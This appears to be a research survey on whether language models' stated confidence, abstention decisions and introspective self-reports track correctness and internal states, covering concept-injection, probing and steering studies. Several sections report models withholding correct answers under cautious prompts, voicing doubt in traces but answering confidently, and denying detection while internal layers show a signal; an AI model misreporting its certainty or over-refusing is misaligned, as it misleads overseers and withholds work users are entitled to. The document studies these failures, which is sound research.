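If a model cites a piece of evidence and says it is 95% sure, its confidence should usually fall when that evidence is removed. No published study seems to have tested stated confidence this way, so the design described here is a proposal.

The closest experiment measured changes in models' answers. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After a model chose B, the researchers withdrew the statement that B had priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score anyway, they correctly kept it only 46.7% of the time. Asking for brief reasoning raised this to 74.5%. The models often treated the loss of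 one reason for an answer as proof that the answer was wrong.

A model's confidence could fall for the same poor reason, so a test needs to check how far it falls. Suppose a prompt describes a fictional machine that has either a faulty pump or a faulty valve, with equal probability. Two independent sensors point to the pump, and each is four times as likely to do so when the pump is at fault as when the valve is. The prompt gives all these figures, along with a few irrelevant details.

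| Change to the prompt | Odds that the pump is at fault | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Remove an irrelevant detail | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Weaken one sensor to twice as likely | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Remove one sensor | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Remove both sensors | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Researchers would run each version many times because models tend to use only a few confidence numbers. Each run would be a new conversation, so that the model's earlier reasoning isn't in its input. To pass, a model should report average confidence about 14 points lower when one sensor is removed than when an irrelevant detail is removed. Because the setting is fictional, the model can't replace the missing evidence with something it remembers.

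Comparing the result with the effect of changing an irrelevant detail is essential because almost any change can affect confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), four replacements for a small model's own wrong answer all lowered its stated confidence by similar amounts, and its stated confidence depended little on whether the answer was right. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) told models to avoid phrases associated with high confidence, such as "options hmm". Calibration error fell in six of seven models, but it also fell in five when the models were told to use the phrases, so being given an instruction may have had more effect than the phrases themselves.

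The design can also test which evidence the model relies on. If a trace mentions only one sensor but removing the other lowers confidence just as much, the model used evidence missing from the trace, as in a failed hint test. If removing either sensor doesn't change the model's confidence, that confidence doesn't depend on the evidence it cites.

Researchers should also measure how often the sampled answers agree. If they agree less often when a sensor is missing but stated confidence stays at 95%, the model has become less certain and its stated confidence doesn't reflect the change. If agreement doesn't change either, the result is harder to interpret, because a model can correctly choose the pump every time whether the probability of a pump fault is 94% or 80%. A probe that estimates the probability of each fault might detect a change that doesn't appear in the answers.

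## Checking whether the model acts on the confidence it states

A model can state 95% confidence without anything depending on it. A more demanding test gives the model a choice that should depend on its confidence, such as whether to answer a question or abstain, whether to keep a question or pass it to a partner, or whether to withdraw an answer it has given. If a model states high confidence in an answer and then withdraws it, either the stated confidence was wrong or something other than confidence influenced the choice.

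Animal researchers use such tests because animals can't describe their confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts one from experiments on rodents. The animal smells a mixture of odours and goes left or right depending on which one dominates. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial, and it should leave sooner when it is less sure of its choice. Unlike animals, language models can also state their confidence, so researchers can compare the stated confidence, the choice and the correct answer for the same question.

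### Why the payoffs have to be fixed

Whether a model should abstain depends on both its confidence and the penalty for an error, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. So a model that rarely abstains may be bad at detecting its errors, or it may just have a low threshold for answering.

The wording of a prompt can change this threshold a lot. Kumaran had GPT-4o answer 2,000 multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA questions and then decide whether to show each answer to a user. A cautious prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option, followed by "It's better to be safe than sorry." A neutral prompt left this out.

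| Prompt | All answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 72% | 65% | 85% |
| Neutral | 35% | 28% | 46% |

GPT-4o withheld twice as many answers with the cautious prompt as with the neutral one, but it was hardly better at picking out the wrong ones. The difference between the last two columns is about 20 percentage points with the cautious prompt and 17 with the neutral.

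Which prompt led to better decisions depends on the penalty for an error. GPT-4o got 64% of the questions right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for errors, showing every answer would score 64 points per hundred questions, compared with 46 for the neutral prompt and 22 for the cautious one. If each error loses 3 points, these scores become −45, −14 and 5, so the order reverses. Neither prompt specified a penalty, so the abstention rates alone can't show whether GPT-4o decided well.

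A comparison of abstention rates therefore needs the same prompt and penalties for every model, preferably with the penalties stated in the prompt. Researchers can also use a measure such as AUROC, which doesn't depend directly on how often a model abstains.

### A rating first and a decision later

Kumaran's test has two phases. In the first, the model answers a question. In a separate prompt, it then sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither prompt mentions a later decision. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating, and decides whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Reasoning models also see their earlier reasoning trace when they rate the answer and when they decide.

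The *decision–truth gap* compares how well confidence predicts the decision with how well it predicts correctness:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}} .$$

For abstention, the AUROC measures how well confidence separates the answers the model commits to from those it withholds, rather than right answers from wrong ones. A positive gap between the abstention AUROC and the correctness AUROC means that confidence predicts whether the model will commit to an answer more accurately than it predicts whether the answer is right.

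Kumaran tested four reasoning models on four question sets. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. Across eight combinations of non-reasoning models and question sets, the median was +0.13. Kumaran also derived confidence from token probabilities and calibrated it on separate questions. The median gap for this measure was close to zero, at +0.02 for the non-reasoning models and −0.03 for the seven reasoning combinations with usable probabilities.

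The table shows some individual results, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model and questions | Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | Stated | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | Token probability | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Pro | Stated | 0.77 | 0.96 | +0.19 |
| Kimi K2 Think, Humanity's Last Exam | Stated | 0.62 | 0.54 | −0.08 |

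Kimi's result is the only negative gap among the reasoning models. Its ratings on that test were nearly all the same, so they could predict very little. In most other cases, the models acted on the confidence they stated, and GPT-OSS did so almost perfectly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But acting on stated confidence doesn't guarantee good decisions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-235B got only 9% right in thinking mode and still committed to 73% of its wrong answers.

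The neutral prompt gave similar gaps for the non-reasoning models, so the warning about missing options doesn't explain the result.

### A perfectly calibrated model can have a gap too

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 40 answers at 90% confidence, 30 at 70% and 30 at 50%, so that 36, 21 and 15 of them are right. It withholds every answer at 50% and commits to the rest. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.72, because some answers at 90% are wrong and half of those at 50% are right. The gap between the two AUROCs is +0.28, well above Kumaran's median, even though this model's confidence is only a good estimate of correctness.

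Kumaran therefore asked whether stated confidence still predicts the decision after removing what it shares with token probabilities, which predicted correctness better in the non-reasoning models. For each model and question set, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token-probability confidence. The *residual* is the stated confidence minus this prediction. For example, if two answers have the same token probability but the model states 95% for one and 75% for the other, their residuals differ by 20 points.

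Kumaran's results fit the view that stated confidence combines a noisy estimate of correctness with a separate tendency to commit to an answer. Kumaran argues that if this view is right, the residual left after removing token probabilities from stated confidence should predict the decision but not correctness, whereas if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate, the residual should predict neither. The residual's AUROC for abstention was above 0.5 in all eight non-reasoning combinations, with a median of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran reversed the procedure and removed stated confidence from token probabilities, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

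The correctness figure of 0.49 is probably somewhat too low, because models give many answers the same rating. Among answers with equal ratings, subtracting the prediction leaves lower residuals for those with higher token probabilities. In one case, Gemma 4 gave a numerical confidence of 100 to nearly 99% of its answers, and the residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215. A nearly constant rating can't contain that much information about correctness, in either direction. Reversing the token probabilities, which had an AUROC of about 0.8, would give about the same figure.

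A separate analysis that avoids this problem supports the same conclusion. Kumaran predicted correctness from token probabilities and both kinds of stated confidence together. Typically, only about 2% of the explained variation was unique to each kind of stated confidence. The same ranking effect also tends to lower the residual's AUROC for abstention, so 0.64 is more likely an underestimate than an overestimate.

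However, the residual test can't distinguish a tendency to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness. Suppose a model overrates its knowledge of sport. It will state high confidence in its sport answers and commit to them, while its token probabilities may be lower. The residual would then predict the decision but not correctness, even though both the stated confidence and the decision came from the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. The result does show that stated confidence and the decision share something beyond the evidence in token probabilities. Kumaran calls this "commit-readiness", which is one interpretation.

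### What Gemma 4's activations predict

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after its answer, before it had seen the prompt for the second phase. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options or answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared after that point.

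We should expect some difference between 0.94 and 0.66, because the decision is the model's own response to a question and answer it has already read, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. It is more useful to compare the probe with what the model reports. Combining both kinds of stated confidence with token probabilities predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, and correctness about as well as the probe did. Gemma's activations therefore contained more information about its coming decision than these measures did, but hardly any more about whether it was right.

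To test whether any of this affects behaviour, Kumaran took the direction in the activations that separated high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probabilities. Pushing the activations along the remaining direction towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. The opposite push had less effect, perhaps because Gemma normally withheld only 15% of its answers. Pushing along the corresponding direction for token probabilities also changed the abstention rate. So both signals can affect whether Gemma abstains, though a strong intervention doesn't show how much each one matters normally.

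The case against stated confidence is weaker for reasoning models. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. For Qwen3-235B in thinking mode on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 and token probabilities had 0.54. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that the probability of an answer after a long trace mostly reflects what the trace already contains. Token probabilities are therefore a poor standard for the residual test in reasoning models, and stated confidence is often still the better available warning of an error.

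### Keeping a question or passing it on

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether a model acts on its confidence without asking the model to state it. In the Delegate Game, the model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt first shows the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. If the teammate got 60% of them right, the model should delegate any question it has less than a 60% chance of answering correctly.

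Good delegation can raise a team's score even when neither member is better overall. Suppose half the questions are easy for a model and half are hard. The model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, while its teammate gets 60% of both kinds right. Each would score 60% alone, but the team scores 75% if the model answers the easy questions and leaves the hard ones to its teammate.

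Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on factual and scientific questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better player.

A model could also delegate sensibly without judging its own knowledge, since a long technical question may look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. With these controls, the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.3. Newer models generally did better. For models that provide token probabilities, the correlation between the decision and the spread of those probabilities in the earlier test reached nearly 0.5.

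Surface features often influenced the decision at least as much, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them. Some were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models leaned towards answering rather than delegating in all but one of Ackerman's comparisons.

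*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, shows how the threshold can change the conclusion. Eight of 11 models gained accuracy through delegation on GPQA, but only two did on SimpleQA. These results may overstate how much worse models are at judging their memory for facts than their ability to reason, because GPT-4o kept too many SimpleQA questions and two Claude 3 models delegated too many. Some other models lost accuracy because they changed right answers to wrong ones during the game. When the researchers instead correlated the decision to keep a question with earlier correctness, the differences between the question sets were much smaller. The highest correlation was 0.32.

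This correlation depends on the threshold, although the interim report treats it as a measure of self-knowledge that doesn't. If a model gets half the questions wrong and delegates only a tenth of them, its correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if it would have got every delegated question wrong. The low correlations in both reports may therefore partly reflect reluctance to delegate. Ackerman also found that models changed nearly 30% of their answers between the earlier test and the game, so the earlier results are an imperfect record of what a model would get right in the game.

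### Questions with no answer, and questions beyond the model

Abstaining is also the right choice when nobody could answer a question as it stands. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. Larger models were little better than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt raised abstention but didn't solve the problem.

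The result fits the incentives of right-or-wrong grading, but a lower abstention rate doesn't show whether training made the model worse at recognising unanswerable questions or whether the model still recognises them and answers anyway.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model abstains for the right reason. The reason matters because an ambiguous question calls for clarification from the user, while a gap in the model's ability calls for a search or another tool. The paper's benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions. The model reasons step by step and then either answers, outputs "Data Uncertain" for a question with no single answer, or outputs "Model Uncertain" for one that it can't solve.

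The researchers know in advance which questions have no single answer. They don't label any question "Model Uncertain" in advance, because that depends on the model. The label counts as correct on any answerable question that the model doesn't answer correctly. If a model uses it on a share $r$ of those questions and wrongly uses it on a share $f$ of the unanswerable ones, its score simplifies to

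$$F=\frac{2r}{1+r+f} .$$

The table gives this score, as a percentage, for the Qwen3 models with and without thinking.

| Model | Mathematics, no thinking | Mathematics, thinking | Knowledge, no thinking | Knowledge, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 36.6 | 12.7 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| 4B | 23.3 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 19.0 |
| 8B | 24.5 | 18.7 | 4.0 | 35.6 |
| 32B | 52.2 | 35.0 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| 235B | 84.8 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 40.5 |

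Thinking lowered the mathematics score for all five models. The largest model was about equally accurate in both modes, at 79% and 80%. Its score of 84.8 without thinking implies that it admitted its own limits on at least 74% of the answerable problems it didn't solve, but with thinking it almost never did. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained for strong reasoning learn to expect every problem to have a solution, and so attribute their failures to the question.

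On knowledge questions, though, thinking raised the score for three of the five models, so it doesn't always make models worse at recognising their limits. The models were prompted to reason step by step in both modes, so the results compare trained thinking modes with ordinary step-by-step answers rather than with answers given without reasoning.

The score also has to be read alongside accuracy. A model that outputs "Model Uncertain" for every answerable question, even those it could have solved, and never for an unanswerable one scores 100 with an accuracy of zero. This doesn't explain GPT-5 mini's 89.5, the best mathematics score, because the model also solved 77% of the answerable problems.

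### Doubt that appears in the trace but not in the answer

A reasoning model can also write down its doubts in the trace and then give a definite answer. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) looked for this in models that answer questions about videos. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of answerable and unanswerable cases. In some of the unanswerable cases, a wall hides the outcome or the video stops before a tumbling die has settled. In others, the video is complete but the question can't be answered, such as one about the weight of a colour.

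Their main score rewards a model for abstaining only where it should:

$$\text{accuracy}\times\max(0,\ A_{\text{unanswerable}}-A_{\text{answerable}}),$$

where accuracy is measured on the answerable cases and each $A$ is the share of cases in which the model abstains. A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never abstains. The best of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 0.29 with a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. It got 63% of the answerable cases right and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones.

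Pramono and colleagues then sampled about 100 unanswerable cases per model in which the model had given a definite answer. For the three models with reasoning traces, between 17% and 24% of the sampled traces expressed doubt that was missing from the answer. These percentages apply only to failures, although the paper's discussion presents them as shares of traces in general.

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often with thinking than without, by 4 to 13 percentage points depending on the type of question. Qwen3-VL abstained less often with thinking, on 29% of the unanswerable cases compared with 38% without. Pramono and colleagues conclude that Gemini abstains in some of the cases where it is uncertain, while Qwen answers despite its uncertainty.

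The rates of doubt can't show whether a model acts on its doubts, because the sample leaves out every case in which doubt led the model to abstain. A model that always acted on its doubts would have a rate of zero, however often it doubted. The rates, 20% for Gemini and 24% for Qwen, are also too close to distinguish with about 100 traces each. A better test would mark doubt in all the traces, including those for answerable cases, and compare how often the model abstains when it expresses doubt and when it doesn't.

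Models sometimes fail to abstain because of how they are prompted. When Pramono and colleagues told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the best score rose to 0.57. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 89% of the hidden outcomes, up from 22%. But the instruction didn't always help. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to name the colour on top of a die when the video showed the outcome, then confidently answered "Blue" when the video hid it.

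An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, suggests how the prompt has this effect. Pramono and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separated unanswerable from answerable cases, then added it while the model responded to answerable questions. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", abstention rose from 11% to 54%. With the prompt that didn't mention abstaining, it rose only from 0% to 1%. In LLaVA, another open model, the intervention worked about equally well with either prompt, and Gemma 4 fell in between. For Qwen, at least, a definite answer to a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining is weak evidence that the model had no internal signal of doubt.

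## Testing whether self-reports use information only the model has

An accurate self-report may use only cues that anyone can see, such as how hard a question looks. To test whether it uses information only the model has, researchers compare the model's predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about the first, made from the same evidence. If the second model predicts equally well, the self-report didn't need private information.

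In this comparison, the first model will wrongly seem to have privileged access if the second is weaker or has seen fewer examples of the first one's behaviour. If the second is much stronger, its general knowledge can hide privileged access that the first does have.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found early evidence of privileged access. They asked models about answers the models hadn't yet given. For example, a model saw the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and had to give the second character of the word it would write next, without first writing out the word or any reasoning. Before training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples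 of the first model's behaviour and tested both on new sets of tasks.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%. General ability therefore doesn't explain the result. GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour, so more data didn't close the gap either.

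The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised a description of itself, that description would have fit its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally works out what it would write, then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models couldn't predict properties of their longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer when challenged with "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

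One of their results is more closely related to confidence. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% probability that the second letter of its answer is "a". On such tasks, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while a different model trained on Llama's behaviour had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so Llama's knowledge of the alternatives must have come from another source.

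Later positive results include *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, a model's own explanation had a small advantage. This could have come partly from models seeing their own reasoning traces, though the Gemma 3 models, which don't write traces, also had an advantage.

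### The nearly identical observer

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model could look introspective simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Llama might predict its own outputs better than GPT-4o does because the two models were built and trained differently. The best control is therefore an observer that is almost identical to the model being tested.

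They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without any special training. One experiment used pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, of which only one is grammatical. A model's direct preference is the difference in the log-probabilities it gives them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2) .$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better and computed a second preference from the probabilities of its two possible replies. If model A can consult its own probabilities, its replies should correlate with its own direct preferences more strongly than with those of a nearly identical model B. Some pairs differed only in the random seed used for training.

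The models did well on both measures, but agreement between them was low. A model's replies predicted another model's probabilities better the more similar the two models were, and being the same model gave no advantage beyond that similarity. The closest comparisons come from one family, OLMo 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about large models. Binder and colleagues' models could predict themselves only after training, so the study doesn't overturn their result. It does show that a model's advantage over a very different model in predicting itself isn't enough to establish privileged access.

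### Whether privileged access should define introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, proposes a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example is a model that writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly infers from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low.

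Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition includes too much. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. They can correctly say they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. This requirement matters in practice because an outside evaluator could replace a self-report that lacks this advantage.

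In a repeat of the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

The temperature example illustrates the definition well but provides little evidence about introspection in general. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores for the next token, so the activations contain no direct record of it. Even a model with excellent access to its activations would have to guess the temperature.

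### Injecting a concept

A more direct approach is to put something into a model's activations that isn't in its input. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published in 2025), calls this *concept injection*. To get a pattern for "all caps", he recorded a Claude model's activations on a text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and replied.

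When Lindsey injected the "all caps" pattern into Claude Opus 4.1, the model replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4 and 4.1 each detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials, none of the released models Lindsey tested falsely reported an injection.

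He sets out criteria for introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy*: the description of the internal state is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on that state, and would change if the state did.
- *Internality*: the influence runs through the activations, and not through text that the model has already written and could read.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the state as a state of its own before describing it. Being pushed to say "love" doesn't count.

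Concept injection tests grounding well because the researcher controls the cause. The timing supports internality, since the model reported an injection before it had written anything that revealed the concept. Lindsey doesn't directly demonstrate the last criterion. He also warns that the model usually fails, that the setting is unnatural, and that the model may invent further details, such as calling the thought "overly intense".

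### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The lack of false reports on control trials doesn't rule this out, because nothing was injected on those trials.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this problem in Llama 3.1 8B. One strong injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

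Lindsey asked Claude unrelated questions during injections, and it didn't answer "yes" more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post that tests 14 open models, argues that counting answers can miss a change in their probabilities. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20. If the probability of "yes" was 0.1%, it rises to only 2%, and the model still says "no". If it was 20%, it rises to 83%. Answers to an absurd factual question could therefore seem unaffected even though the injection multiplies the odds by just as much.

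In the post's direct comparison of scores, injection shifts answers to the detection question no more than answers to factual questions on average, although individual models differ widely in both directions. Injection also tends to weaken a firm "yes", which suggests a push towards uncertainty. In another test, models are asked about one concept, such as oceans, while either that concept or an unrelated one is injected. None of the models was significantly more inclined to say "yes" when the concepts matched. Nobody outside Anthropic can run these tests on Claude's activations, so the results don't show what happened in Claude.

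Asking the model *where* the injection is avoids this problem, because a bias towards answering "yes" doesn't help it locate the sentence. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and Llama identified the right one up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This worked only when they injected the concept in an early layer.

But locating an injection may not require much self-knowledge. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a linear probe to find which of nine sentences contained the injection in OLMo 3 32B. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, well above the 11.1% expected by chance. Early in pretraining it reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. It had learned to report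 a trace that was easy to read all along. This doesn't imply that it can report on parts of its processing that are harder to read.

### Noticing that something is there without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) are larger studies that repeated Lindsey's experiment on open models. The table compares their results with those for Claude. The rates for Qwen and Llama are from the best layer and exclude incoherent replies.

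| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, weaker injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts and examined the models' wrong guesses. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whichever concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. The guess is sometimes right because the injected pattern is still active and makes related words more likely.

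They support this by changing the model's earlier reply from "Ok" to the name of the concept, such as "Bread". In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice an effect on themselves and then invent a plausible cause.

The controls also show that a bias towards answering "yes" explains some of the reports. With a strong injection at the layer where detection was highest, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias doesn't seem to explain all of the reports.

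An independent replication on Llama 3.1 405B failed. In 400 injection trials, the model never gave a coherent reply that reported the injection and then correctly named the concept. The choice of layer may explain the apparent conflict with the table. The replication used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where Lindsey had found the strongest effect in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results for Llama from a much earlier layer, and correct naming fell as low as 0.7% in later layers. At that rate, we would expect only about three successes in 400 trials, and fewer if incoherent replies count as failures. The replication also used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model. It shows that Claude's result doesn't transfer to Llama at the same relative depth, but not that Llama can't detect injections.

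In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated text from injections.

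Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection requires privileged access, but they argue that introspection in the strong sense also needs a representation *about* the model's own states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded some size. The report would be accurate and grounded, but the program wouldn't be monitoring itself in any interesting way. They conclude only that success on the test can't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

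### What post-training adds and hides

Macar and colleagues found that the ability to tell injections from control trials depends on post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which they tested after each stage of training, false reports fell to nearly zero only after a form of preference training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training it to imitate just the better answers didn't have this effect, and neither did training it on pairs with the better and worse labels shuffled.

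Gemma's detection of disturbances to its activations was traced to two groups of features. "Gate" features in later layers produce a "no" by default, and "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers suppress the gate features when something has disturbed the activations. This resembles the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where recognising a name suppresses a default refusal to answer.

Other effects of post-training seem to hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. They call detection robust, and several differently worded prompts produced no false reports. But when a prompt asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, the model detected fewer injections and gave more false reports. A model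 would need to do well on this version of the test to be useful for volunteering warnings.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a signal of an injected concept inside a model whose answers denied detecting one. They injected the concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking whether the model detected it. The model could detect it only through what remained in its stored activations. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the researchers read intermediate layers as if they were the model's output, "yes" was far more likely after an injection, approaching 100% in some conditions. The signal weakened sharply in the last few layers.

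The researchers next added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was now 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. It hardly changed for unrelated questions with obvious answers, but shifted by up to 25.8 points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Part of the effect may therefore come from general uncertainty.

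Other results count against the explanation that the model needed accurate information about itself. With a vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the best of the six versions contained meaningless filler text of the same length. The average of the model's accuracy on trials with an injection and its accuracy on trials without one was 84%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered this average from 75.2% to 37.9%. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no signal, but no single prompt reliably elicits the signal.

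### From noticing an injection to doubting an answer

None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell that its answer may be wrong. An injection disturbs the activations from outside, so they no longer fit the text, but a wrong answer usually comes from ordinary processing. When Haiku invented the Karpathy reference, there may have been nothing unusual to detect. Even when something is unusual, as with Goel and colleagues' corrupted steps, a model may not express any doubt. As Binder and colleagues point out, correctness also depends on facts outside the model, unlike the next word it would write.

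One result hints at a connection. Macar and colleagues compared the injected concepts that Gemma tended to detect with those it tended to miss. The direction separating the two groups promoted words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end, and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. They suggest it represents something like confidence. It predicts which injections the model will notice, but they didn't test whether it predicts errors.

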